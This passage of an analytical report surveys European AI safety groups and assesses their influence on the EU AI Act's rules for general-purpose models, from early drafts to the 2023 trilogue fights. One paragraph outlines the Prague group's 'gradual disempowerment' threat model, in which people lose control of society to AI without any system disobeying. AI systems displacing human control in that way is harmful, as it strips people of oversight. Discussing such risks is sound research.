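The Future of Life Institute is an American organisation, founded in the Boston area in 2014, that only later hired people to work on EU policy. Whether it counts as a continental group is disputed. The argument for including it is its staff. Its *About us*, which dates from before the Act was adopted, lists Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who ran its European policy before taking charge of its policy worldwide, and Risto Uuk, who studied in Tallinn and had done research for the Commission on trustworthy AI. However, its leadership and money are outside continental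 Europe. The institute is therefore not "based in continental Europe" in the plain sense, though its Brussels team is as much a part of the local scene as anyone.

The institute was working on the Act early, when most continental groups did not exist or had not yet hired anyone to work on it. Counting its work would therefore give the continental groups a much longer record by which to judge their influence.

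The institute then had two European priorities, AI and a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The AI Act exempts military systems, so it did not help with the weapons ban. On AI, the institute both lobbied and provided reference material. Uuk's newsletter still provides such material in late 2026, and its readers include officials and company lawyers who care little about extreme risks.

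The Future Society also started in the United States, where it grew out of a student initiative at Harvard's Kennedy School in 2014. Its leading founder, Nicolas Miailhe, is French, and the group became steadily more European as its work on the AI Act grew. It has always focused more on bringing people together than the Future of Life Institute has. Its Athens Roundtable, for instance, gathers judges, officials, companies and researchers to discuss AI and the rule of law.

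Pour Demain began in Switzerland, where it advises on national technology policy, and later opened an office in Brussels. Switzerland is not in the EU and has no vote on its laws, but Swiss firms that sell AI in the EU have to obey them, so a Swiss think tank that wants to influence those laws has to make its case abroad. Pour Demain and The Future Society were still active in November 2026, when they wrote to the EU's heads of government jointly with CeSIA.

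The Centre for Future Generations is the only one of the five that began as a general Brussels think tank on new technologies. It works on biotechnology, neurotechnology and climate interventions as well as AI. Its AI team became known for proposing a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. Member governments would fund one institution with enough computing power to train leading models and do safety research on them. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki pressed the Commission to go beyond earlier versions of the idea, which had been about using AI in science. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) then published a blueprint for the institution in *Building CERN for AI*.

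The Centre for Future Generations' later report, *AI Preparedness*, illustrates how the centre works. It starts from five possible futures, ranging from one where progress slows to one where AI systems automate their own improvement. Evaluators scored more than forty policies on urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and how well each would hold up across the five futures, and each evaluator chose a top ten. The final list of twenty includes safety research, making open models harder to misuse, and hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, but also a single European capital market and less dependence on imported energy.

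This is a sensible way to advise officials who do not know which future they will get. Its weakness is that governments will pick the policies they can pass, while the centre warns that the twenty work as a system and that leaving some out undermines the rest. The centre rates the first policy on its list, the single capital market, as politically unlikely and highly difficult. It would help governments to know which safety measures are still worth having alone.

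The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) no longer employs the team behind the CERN proposal. Its board decided to turn the advanced AI programme into a separate foundation, Arq, led by Max Reddel, and explained in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that the field was moving fast enough to need its own institution. Arq is financially and operationally independent. By June 2026 it was operating in Brussels, with Daan Juijn as director of research and Alex Petropoulos as chief of staff. Both co-wrote the CERN proposal with Reddel. Most authors of the centre's 2024 and 2025 AI reports now work at Arq, though the centre still covers AI among other technologies.

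The split leaves Brussels with a think tank, Arq, devoted entirely to what it calls transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did. Its brief is narrower than the centre's, and riskier because Arq, unlike a foundation that works on four technologies, can't shift its attention if AI progress stalls or policymakers in Brussels lose interest.

In Brussels, a community for individuals came after the offices. In *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, Gáspár described plans to hire a founding team for a local group, with help from an organiser of the city's effective altruists. He was asking contacts in Brussels whether they had enough chances to meet their peers. Another group, the Brussels AGI Collective, has since held evenings with speakers such as Juijn and Petropoulos.

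### The Netherlands, Switzerland, Prague and Spain

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started PauseAI in the Netherlands in the spring of 2023 to demonstrate against the race to build more powerful AI. One of its first protests was outside Microsoft's office in Brussels. PauseAI Global's *Legal Information* dates the Dutch foundation, Stichting PauseAI, to 13 February 2024, and the foundation has had charitable tax status since that day. Its modest first policy plan was to recruit volunteers, inform the public and hold events. By then the idea was spreading by itself, since a few determined people with placards could start a national branch. The movement was due to return to Brussels in December 2025 for *PauseCon Brussels 2025*, a three-day gathering.

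The directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists a Dutch Network for AI Safety, set up to build a national community for people in the field.

Switzerland's groups reflect the institutions around them. Lausanne has EPFL, one of Europe's leading technical universities. Graduates of the first French bootcamp founded a group in the city that is now called Safe AI Lausanne, a student association that runs courses, reading groups and talks. Geneva has the UN's European headquarters, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance opened there in 2021 to help diplomats deal with long-term risks. AI has since become its main subject. Students who want to understand neural networks and diplomats who negotiate resolutions about them need very different help, so it makes sense that separate organisations serve them.

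Prague's contribution is mainly research. Jan Kulveit, who had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set up the Alignment of Complex Systems group at Charles University in 2022. The group studies what happens when many AI systems, people, companies and states interact, whereas most alignment research deals with one AI system at a time.

Its best-known idea is gradual disempowerment. Governments and companies treat people tolerably well partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI takes over more and more of that work, a state that draws its revenue from automated industry will have less reason to listen to its citizens, and each step towards this may look reasonable to whoever takes it. People could lose control of their societies without any AI system disobeying. If the argument is right, solving alignment for each system would not be enough.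 Critics can answer that voters and owners would notice and object long before the process was complete, but they would have to do so while they still had the power to change course.

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. Groups like Kulveit's got many of their ideas from the institute and have outlasted it, which would have been surprising in 2018.

Spain's Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks) calls itself a science-diplomacy organisation and covers all Spanish-speaking countries. It works on several kinds of catastrophic risk, including AI. It switched to English when it wanted to influence the EU, as in *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024), which examined Europe's public supercomputers and the Commission's plans to build "AI factories" around them.

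### A network of small groups

In March 2023, researchers and organisers from several countries set up the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) because the groups hardly knew of one another. In *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)*, Kran (2023) argued that a European body could deal with European matters such as the AI Act. Free movement also made it easy for members to meet.

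ENAIS's most useful service is probably AI Safety Collab, a shared course. A volunteer in a small town who wants to teach AI safety alone has to find a syllabus, advertise, sort applications and recruit discussion leaders, and may well give up before the first session. With the shared course, ENAIS handles the administration centrally and the volunteer looks after the participants. ENAIS estimated in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter local organizer sign-ups open* that registering a group takes about 15 minutes. ENAIS also publishes a newsletter and a directory, and *There are now monthly coordination calls for European AIS field builders* announced calls that last 25 minutes.

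These groups are only loosely connected. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, by an organiser in Zürich, praises ENAIS but describes a much larger organisation that could hand out money and start groups where none exist. According to the post, ENAIS has probably stayed small because it has too little funding and because the national organisations it would link are still weak. The post proposes starting with a group in one city, expanding it to the whole country, and then joining up with neighbouring countries. Starting locally is a way to test interest, and little is lost if nobody comes.

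The post's own cases show that other orders can also work. AI Safety Bulgaria started in 2024 with volunteers who ran online courses for the whole country, and later held meetings in Sofia. That suits a small country, where no single city may have enough interested people. EffiSciences was national from the beginning but concentrated on four schools. KIRA and Arq don't fit this order either, because neither started with a reading group.

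The post also recommends that AI safety groups separate from effective altruism. A civil servant or engineer interested in AI may not want to join a movement about doing good, and effective altruists who care most about malaria may feel crowded out. However, many people first hear about AI safety at effective altruist events, and the movement's offices and conferences save new groups a lot of work. In Berlin and Brussels, the separation is partial at best. Both cities have groups with "AI safety" in their names, but those groups drew on local effective altruists to get started.

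### Where a group starts and what it becomes

Whether a group began with students or with policy has mainly affected how it finds staff. EffiSciences spent two years training people before CeSIA began to lobby in earnest, and could then hire from its own courses. A policy office can be talking to ministries within months, but it has to hire people trained elsewhere, often at Oxford, where Privitera, Fox and Brakel all studied. Continental groups have made it much less necessary to emigrate to work in the field, but people still need to have spent time abroad.

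Groups choose their language to suit the people they want to reach. KIRA publishes its appeals to German ministries in German, and PauseAI Germany does the same with its demands. AI Safety Berlin holds its events in English because much of its audience moved to the city from abroad, but this keeps the meetups somewhat separate from German politics, since local party officials are unlikely to attend an evening discussion about AI in English.

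Where a group is based also depends on its work. Groups that want to change laws have offices in capitals or in Brussels, the Simon Institute is near the UN, and technical groups form around universities. Only the protest movement seems not to depend on location, since it can start wherever its volunteers live.

The field is also very small. People from KIRA, Arq, Oxford and elsewhere wrote Europe 2031, which thanks Privitera, Leicht and Henry Papadatos of SaferAI for their help. People who read each other's drafts tend to reach similar conclusions. When several of these organisations ask for the same clause, an official may see broad agreement in civil society, though much of that agreement comes from a few dozen people who have known each other for years.

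KIRA, the Centre for Future Generations and the Spanish observatory have all published proposals on Europe's computing power, a focus that was hard to foresee in 2022. Their reasons are partly about safety, because public researchers cannot study advanced models without chips, and partly tactical, because European governments currently want to discuss computing power and will listen to groups with good figures on it. But industry associations and economic advisers also want more data centres. If Germany builds them, that will be weak evidence that KIRA has influence and no evidence that it has influence over safety.

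## Three views of how much influence these groups have

People who follow these groups disagree about how much they matter. Optimists, many of whom work for the groups, think a few well-informed people can change a law. Critics think the groups have too much influence and that their agenda comes from Britain and California. Sceptics think governments, companies and events determine policy, and that the groups often take part in discussions but seldom change the outcome.

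### Optimists: a few informed people can change policy

When CeSIA launched, it wrote that many AI developers and policymakers, and most of the public, were "completely oblivious" to the risk of catastrophe. Under its theory of change, technical solutions are of little use if nobody in power sees a need for them, so its courses, research and briefings are meant to make people aware of the risk. Its videos and newspaper articles work more slowly, on the theory that officials also listen to their families and colleagues. CeSIA says it looks for work that others would probably not do.

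CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a fundraising appeal from late 2025, applies this thinking to diplomacy. CeSIA asked for at least $150,000 to turn a public call for red lines into international agreements, and listed seven levels of success. At the lowest, CeSIA learns something and shares it. Further up, ministers become more aware of the risks and AI companies agree on common thresholds. At the top, the UN adopts a resolution that starts negotiations by the end of 2026. The lowest levels are so easy to reach that the project could hardly fail outright, but CeSIA acknowledged that it would have to give up the ambitious part of its diplomacy if no government agreed to champion the cause.

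The optimists have good evidence that officials lack expertise. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* quotes Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, who says there are very few European AI experts to hire. Many leave for higher American salaries, and those who stay tend to prefer Paris or Amsterdam to Brussels. An official writing a rule on testing AI models may therefore welcome help from anyone who has tested one.

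That official may also have more power than outsiders would guess. In *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, a 2026 post addressed to effective altruists, current and former European Commission staff report that even fairly junior officials can make important decisions, especially on technical points that nobody regards as political, such as which evaluations AI companies must run. Some officials have almost sole control over entire chapters of a proposal, and this depends much more on their unit than on their rank. A good memo to the right official could therefore have more influence than a meeting with a commissioner.

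The staff themselves conclude instead that effective altruists should join the civil service, which they think often achieves more than lobbying it. They guess that the EU institutions together employ about two dozen people who are effective altruists or close to it, although the Commission alone has a staff of around 32,000. In their view, often none of what such a person achieves would have happened otherwise, because whoever else got the job would have cared about other things. One commenter doubted this, pointing out that the health and environment departments have attracted idealists for decades, many of whom may never have heard of effective altruism.

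The optimists' case also depends on how few people do this work. Early in 2022, the forum post *Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* put the number of effective altruists working on EU AI policy at about five full-time equivalents. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The Council had just added the concept of general-purpose AI to its draft of the AI Act, and someone would have to define it. According to the post, such definitions could shape how industry works for 15 to 30 years, because laws change slowly. If so, one more person could have had an unusually large effect.

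### The Brussels effect

The most advanced AI models come from the United States and China, but optimists think lobbying in Brussels can still affect them because EU rules can spread to the rest of the world. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It is de facto when companies follow EU rules outside the EU because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Microsoft, for instance, extended EU privacy standards to its customers worldwide. The effect is de jure when other governments copy the law.

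Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, made the most detailed case that this would happen with AI. A company will apply EU rules elsewhere if

- the EU market is too big to abandon;
- the EU's rules are stricter than other countries' rules;
- the EU is competent enough to write and enforce workable rules;
- customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or worse;
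- keeping a separate version for other markets is expensive.

The last condition holds when compliance requires a basic change early in development, because the company would then have to maintain two products in parallel. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively concluded that both forms of the effect were likely for parts of the Act, and were most confident about high-risk products such as medical devices. The Commission's draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, but they thought developers might still adapt them so that products built on them would meet EU requirements by default. A clause won in Brussels would then also protect people outside the EU.

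Some of the earliest doubts came from the Effective Altruism Forum itself. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* argues that the conditions for a de facto effect hold if private companies improve AI gradually, but that most of these conditions fail if governments and a few companies race for a decisive lead. In a race, the winner would gain far more than the European market is worth, developers held back by EU rules would move or lose to rivals who had moved, and EU institutions would lack diplomatic tools strong enough to change its course.

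*Should you work in the European Union to do AGI governance?* lists more objections, including some its author rejects. One is that EU law hardly touches foreign military projects. Another is that it would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, which earn less in Europe. A third is that nobody could show that a recommendation from effective altruists would make the Act better than it would otherwise have been. A fourth is that if AGI arrived within about five years, the law would come too late to change how industry works. The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, when most of the five years had passed.

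The de jure effect has been weak so far, especially for the rules the groups care about most. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for the Act's ideas in the laws and guidance of countries without a leading AI developer. Some had adopted its category of high-risk systems, but none had adopted its class of general-purpose models by name. Korea has, however, passed binding duties that apply to developers. One co-author works for The Future Society, so the finding does not come from opponents of the groups. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the American think tank CEPA, also found few countries copying the Act.

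It is harder to tell whether companies apply the Act's standards outside the EU. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a sample of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU. But a US company that sells in Germany has to deal with the Act anyway, and mentioning the Act doesn't mean following it at home. By contrast, *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that only Mistral, a European company, referred to the Act in its privacy documents. This is also weak evidence, because companies are unlikely to put rules on dangerous capabilities in a privacy policy.

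Schwab and colleagues report a better argument on each side. The argument against a Brussels effect is that EU privacy law made companies rebuild the systems that handled their data, and running a second, laxer set made no sense, whereas an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and give Europeans more paperwork. The argument for it is that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself. A company that makes its model refuse to help with biological weapons has little reason to train another version that helps people outside Europe. The Brussels effect may therefore be strongest for the kind of rule that AI safety groups want, even if it is weak for the Act as a whole.

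If the optimists are right, the groups' wording should have been adopted mainly in technical passages that few others lobbied on, and before politicians had taken positions. Their influence should also shrink once a subject attracts wide attention and large companies send their own experts.

### Critics: the agenda comes from Britain and California

One group of critics thinks AI safety draws attention away from people AI is already harming. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three colleagues criticized the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They argued that it focused on imagined superhuman minds while companies were already exploiting workers and concentrating power. European rights groups had campaigned on the AI Act over issues such as police use of face recognition and AI at borders. On this view, time that negotiators spend on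 hypothetical catastrophes leaves less for these issues.

In *AI Safety* (2024), Deepak P., a computer scientist in Belfast, goes further and argues that the idea of safety can itself hide such harms. Software with no bug, which nobody has hacked, might reject a woman's job application without explanation, for reasons that correlate with her gender. She can't show what went wrong, and a company could still call the software safe. Deepak P. thinks technology executives welcome AI safety partly because it doesn't interfere with their business and gives harmful products a "veneer of safety".

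He also thinks the shift had already reached the AI Act. In the 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, while a press release about the December 2023 deal referred to making AI safe. This is weak evidence because a press release is not the law. During the same negotiations, Parliament won a ban on software that reads people's emotions at work and in schools, which addresses present harms. The argument about limited attention is stronger, but testing it would require knowing what negotiators would have discussed instead.

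The critics can point to the groups' people and ideas as signs of where the agenda comes from. Several leading staff studied at Oxford. Siegmann worked at an Oxford institute and Anderljung at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so even the case for lobbying in Brussels owes much to Oxford. People who learned the subject from the same books tend to worry about the same things, so none of this requires bad faith or secret instructions.

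Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of the Act at the Commission, has nearly the opposite complaint, that fear produced a bad law. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* recounts his September 2025 interview with the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*. By his account, ChatGPT appeared when the Council was a week from finishing its position, which created "enormous time pressure" and encouraged apocalyptic scenarios. Politicians also wanted to pass something before the 2024 elections. They added rules for general-purpose models to a law designed around particular uses of AI, instead of starting a separate, careful process. Mazzini now wants to halt the Act or change it substantially, and doubts that AI as a technology should have its own law.

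Mazzini made a related criticism to Spence in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*. He said that some policymakers could not tell automation from intelligence, and that others concentrated too much on "extreme, hypothetical risks". In his view, Parliament and the Council kept adding obligations when they should have been refining the existing ones. He expects large companies to manage because they have lawyers, and small European ones to suffer most.

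Mazzini was in a position to know, and the dates fit his account, but alarm about AI can explain only part of what he dislikes. Silicon Continent points out that the high-risk categories, which it describes as just as harmful, are older than ChatGPT. Erixon, in *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, agrees that the Act is flawed but traces many of the flaws to its basic legal concepts, which were in Mazzini's draft.

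Instead of the Act's concern with catastrophe, Deepak P. wants companies to reveal how their systems reach decisions, and Mazzini wants to close specific gaps in existing law. Both believe the fear of catastrophe has real power, which supports the optimists' view. But critics may overestimate that power, because blaming a well-funded movement for a defeat is easier than admitting that their own arguments failed to persuade.

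If the critics are right, one would expect EU rules to follow the priorities of the Anglophone hubs, such as computing thresholds and tests for dangerous capabilities. One would also expect rights groups to lose influence wherever their agenda competes with the hubs' for policymakers' time, and the continental groups to change their priorities when the hubs do.

### Sceptics: states, companies and events decide

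A sceptic would conclude from Mazzini's account that Parliament cared about general-purpose AI mainly because millions of people were using ChatGPT, so nobody in Paris or Berlin had to persuade it. Silicon Continent gives a reason the EU would write rules even apart from AI. The EU's budget is only about 1 percent of its members' income, so an ambitious official who cannot spend much money makes a career by writing rules.

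The Digital Omnibus, which delayed parts of the Act, is the sceptics' best recent evidence. CEPA's *The Washington Effect* describes a new Commission more interested in competitiveness than the last one, and an American government that was removing its own AI safety rules. The Commission proposed the delay after large technology companies pushed for it, and World Commerce Review's *Europe’s regulatory double bind* notes that Washington had linked tariff relief to changes in EU digital law. CeSIA objected that the proposal would let AI providers decide for themselves whether their systems were exempt. The Omnibus passed anyway. Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* reports that it took effect six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply.

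The Omnibus left the dates for the rules on general-purpose models unchanged, and these were the rules the safety groups most wanted to keep. Sceptics need to explain why the pressure that delayed another part of the law did not delay these rules.

Anton Leicht is a sceptic even though he is one of KIRA's registered lobbyists. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, countries without a leading AI developer cannot expect to control how others build the technology. In his view, the EU could once impose technology rules on foreign companies because few people were paying attention, but AI is now central to American strategy, and any serious enforcement against an American developer would be politically fragile. Leicht thinks these countries would do better to govern how people use AI at home. If he is right, even a group that does its work well in Brussels can have little effect on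 the models it worries about.

A case from animal welfare suggests that even large public support may not secure a policy. The Commission had promised to propose a ban on cages after a citizens' initiative gathered 1.4 million signatures, but in 2023 it dropped a much wider reform of farm animal welfare after large protests by farmers. *More EAs should consider working for the EU*, written by Commission staff, describes this case but adds that senior officials probably had some choice in how to react. No AI safety group on the continent has nearly that many supporters.

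Sceptics can accept that the groups are sometimes useful, because a ministry that has already decided to act needs a draft and may take one from whoever has it ready. But if the sceptics are right, the groups should succeed mostly where a government already agrees with them and no powerful company objects, and countries without such groups should adopt similar policies under similar pressure.

### Where the views part

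The most direct disagreement is over whether the groups changed any legal text. Segerie states that the final Code of Practice includes CeSIA's recommendations "verbatim". Anyone with the submissions and the dated drafts could check this. A match would be good evidence of uptake, but the drafters may have already wanted such a clause and only borrowed the wording. A legal text can also adopt ideas without copying their wording. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* says the term "systemic risk" echoes AI safety research, but notes that the Act does not engage with alignment or control. The Code goes further and lists loss of control among the risks. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, has documented that companies lobbied on the same rules, so a clause's final form may also reflect a compromise with them.

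Shared backgrounds are harder to interpret. Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, is also a researcher at Oxford, according to his OECD profile. He has worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, France's economy ministry and a department of the European Parliament, and was an independent expert in the Code of Practice process. Critics see such a career as evidence of a network, while optimists see someone who understands both AI and government. But knowing officials does not necessarily change what they do. *More EAs should consider working for the EU* describes conversations about effective altruism with friends in the Commission. Many were curious, but none changed their policy area because of it. Better evidence of influence would be a decision that an official with these ties made differently from colleagues without them.

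Advice and shocks are hard to separate because they often work together. CeSIA points to the economist Raghuram Rajan, who told central bankers in 2005 that new financial products had made the world riskier. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called Rajan's premise "slightly Luddite", and three years later the banks collapsed. CeSIA takes this as a reason to fix AI's institutions before a crash, but a sceptic could conclude that good advice fails until a crash comes. In research cited by Schwab and colleagues, the London think tank Chatham House expects meaningful global coordination on AI only after a crisis that crosses borders.

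A shock like ChatGPT's release can explain why governments act when they do, but it explains little about what they write into law. ChatGPT reached Japan and Brazil as well as Europe, and neither country created a legal category like the EU's for general-purpose models. Something in Europe made the difference, perhaps the safety groups' advice or just the fact that the EU already had an unfinished AI law when ChatGPT came out.

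The views also differ on how much influence donors have. CeSIA's early funders included Longview Philanthropy in London, the American Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the German donation platform Effektiv Spenden. According to CeSIA, Longview recommended it for $2 million over two years in December 2025, some months after CeSIA launched its call for red lines. That timing suggests Longview was backing an existing plan. Donors can still set a field's agenda without giving instructions, because they choose which groups can pay salaries. A researcher would have to look at the applications donors turned down to measure this influence.

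## Did they shape the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models?

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose. A language model can sort job applications, filter spam and write poems, so it has no single intended purpose, and the proposal gave its developer hardly any duties. The Commission left this gap knowingly. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) quotes Council minutes showing that the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated".

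Less than three years later, all 27 governments accepted a law with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. AI safety groups had asked for such rules early on. But other organisations wanted them too, and ChatGPT came out halfway through the negotiations, so any judgement of the safety groups' influence depends largely on who asked for what, and when.

### In the draft before ChatGPT

The Future of Life Institute opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as work on the proposal began. In its feedback to the Commission that August, it asked for the law to cover AI systems with many possible uses. In November Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, put general-purpose AI into a draft for the first time. However, Wang (2025) compared the successive drafts in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI in the EU* and found that this one mostly excluded the systems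 the institute wanted covered. The law would apply to such a system only if it had a purpose that the law already covered, or became part of a product that did.

France reversed this when it chaired the Council in the first half of 2022. In its June draft, it presumed that a general-purpose system could end up in a high-risk use, and gave the provider some of the duties for high-risk systems before the product went on sale. A provider could avoid these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions. Some governments welcomed the plan, and others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the law.

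The large American companies opposed the proposed rules for general-purpose models. Google told the Commission in July 2022 that some of the requirements "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice". Microsoft wrote to the Czech government, which was next to chair the Council, that the law needed no section on general-purpose AI. The US government sent similar objections. The Verge Today reports that OpenAI met Commission officials in June 2022 and argued in a white paper that September that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself.

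The companies thought the duties belonged to whoever adapts a model for a particular job, because only that company knows how it will be used. This is partly true. A supplier of software to clinics knows that its chatbot will advise patients, and the model's developer may not. But the supplier cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. Small firms therefore had their own reason to want duties for developers. Schyns reports that when BSA, a software lobby that Microsoft created, collected signatures against the French plan, the European Digital SME Alliance advised its members not to sign.

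Politico profiled the Future of Life Institute in the weeks after Elon Musk, one of its donors, took over Twitter. According to NEWS.am's account of the article, the institute's three-person Brussels team had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the law, and Google and Microsoft had ended up on the losing side. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the conservative MEP Axel Voss, found the team pragmatic and competent in law and technology, though sometimes too worried. His assessment is useful because Voss wanted lighter rules than the institute did. Zenner and the institute's Anthony Aguirre also took part in the same roundtable on defining general-purpose AI, according to *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*.

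The institute also wanted to widen the ban on manipulative AI, which covered only subliminal techniques in the Commission's draft. Dragoș Tudorache, one of Parliament's two rapporteurs for the Act, pushed for this too, and the final ban also covers deliberately deceptive techniques. A profile based on a few interviews is good evidence of the institute's access and reputation, but it can't establish what the drafts would have contained without the institute.

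The Council then agreed on a weaker version of the French plan. Its text left the duties to be set in a later act, which the Commission was to adopt within 18 months, and kept the exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses. Wang dates the text to 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Council had been arguing about rules for general-purpose models for a year when ChatGPT was released, so the EU did not start regulating these models because of ChatGPT. This also weakens Mazzini's account of the rules as a product of the panic that followed.

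### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT probably made the rules stricter and certainly made them more urgent. In December 2022, Parliament's drafters still left general-purpose AI out of the high-risk class and noted that they would deal with it separately. By March 2023, Tudorache and his co-rapporteur Brando Benifei wanted to treat as high-risk any system that could write complex texts without human oversight. Voss objected that this would cover many harmless activities.

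That spring, a coalition led by researchers from the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and the Mozilla Foundation published a brief on the same question. Timnit Gebru, who had just criticised the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, helped lead the coalition. According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 people and organisations signed the brief. The coalition asked lawmakers to regulate general-purpose AI from development onwards and to stop developers from escaping responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute also wanted both measures.

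The two camps disagreed sharply about which harms mattered most, and the coalition also warned against narrow tests that companies could treat as a formality, as the AI Now Institute's summary explains. But an MEP concerned about biased training data could support duties for developers without considering loss of control. This makes it much harder to credit safety groups with these duties, because the coalition gave Parliament another reason to adopt much the same text.

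LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that publishes open data sets and models, took a different position. In April 2023, it wrote to Parliament that rules designed for large companies could make open-source research impossible in Europe, and asked for duties proportionate to the risk. Parliament did not exempt open foundation models.

The text Parliament adopted in June 2023 put duties on "foundation models", a Stanford University term for models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Under a new Article 28b, providers would have to show that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament deleted the exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses.

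Safety groups were a small part of the lobbying around this text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* counted 277 meetings registered by MEPs in 2023, up to mid-October, whose entries referred to AI. Of these, 185 were with companies or trade associations and about one in ten were with civil society. The imbalance was greater at the Commission, where senior officials held 84 of their 97 meetings on AI with industry.

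The figures include only meetings that politicians and officials disclosed, and the "civil society" category combines safety groups with organisations that have quite different aims. The figures also measure access rather than influence. The busiest month in Parliament was March, with 67 meetings, but three months later MEPs passed a text that the companies disliked.

Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless counts that text as a success for them, because Parliament had given up the idea of making all general-purpose systems high-risk. Wang reads it as a defeat for them, because it was much stricter than the Council's version. Both sources describe the same clauses but compare them with different drafts. Safety groups can likewise make the final Act look like a victory or a loss by choosing which draft to compare it with. In February 2023, Schyns considered it clear that lawmakers would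 postpone the discussion of general-purpose AI, but they did not.

### Three governments against binding rules

In October 2023 Spain was chairing the Council and working on a compromise with stricter rules for more powerful models. Providers of the most powerful ones might have had to accept regular outside audits. The Future Society estimated that this would affect about ten providers. The plan became public on 17 October. Four days earlier, Microsoft had sent governments a paper in which it asked them to regulate only the most capable models. Wang reports that Microsoft proposed using computing power to decide which models qualified.

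In November Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's negotiators walked out. The three governments then set out their position in a joint paper. Euractiv (2023) reported that they wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, at first without sanctions. According to Agence Europe, developers would publish data sheets listing their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies, and a European body would write guidelines. The law would regulate only the uses of AI. France was now opposing the principle behind its own draft of 17 months earlier.

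The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the turn to pressure from the countries' own AI companies. Mistral, founded that spring, had hired Cédric O, a former French digital minister close to President Macron, to manage its relations with the EU. In *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, Vranken says O played a key role in the French government's opposition and helped initiate a letter from 150 European companies that attacked Parliament's text. The German developer Aleph Alpha met members of the federal government 12 times between June and November 2023, and its founder addressed the cabinet in August.

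Wang makes the fullest case that these two companies weakened the law. The work is an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, but it draws on a wide range of drafts, position papers and minutes. Wang traces each change in the text from June 2022 to December 2023 and tests three reasons why small European firms might have succeeded where Google and Microsoft had failed. Wang finds that the European firms had private access to their own governments, which trusted them more because they stood for European independence in technology. Wang rules out the third reason, a better message, because the American companies also argued that the rules would harm European competitiveness.

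The comparison is clever because the message was much the same but the results differed. However, the thesis acknowledges that many documents were unavailable and that its evidence on trust is indirect. The French and German governments may also have already wanted national champions and invited the companies in for that reason. The thesis contains some minor errors, such as giving the Act's computing threshold in operations per second instead of total operations. Because it studies companies, it cannot show whether safety groups prevented a bigger retreat.

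Some independent evidence supports the idea that a domestic AI industry changes the politics. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) studied 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation. Businesses wanted laxer rules than other groups did, and the gap was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry. The study did not measure whether organisations got the rules they wanted.

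The safety groups responded quickly to the joint paper. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* argued that a voluntary code cannot bind a company that leaves it, as X had left the EU's code on disinformation. It also pointed out that developers already published data sheets like those in the joint paper, and that nobody outside the companies checked them. In the same week, KIRA's Daniel Privitera made his case for limiting strict rules to the strongest models.

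Privitera's request was close to the final outcome, but the idea was neither new nor unique to safety groups. Spain had proposed tiers in October, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral had also asked lawmakers to focus on the most powerful models. The idea meant weaker rules than Parliament's text but stronger ones than the joint paper, which was the starting point for the German officials KIRA was addressing.

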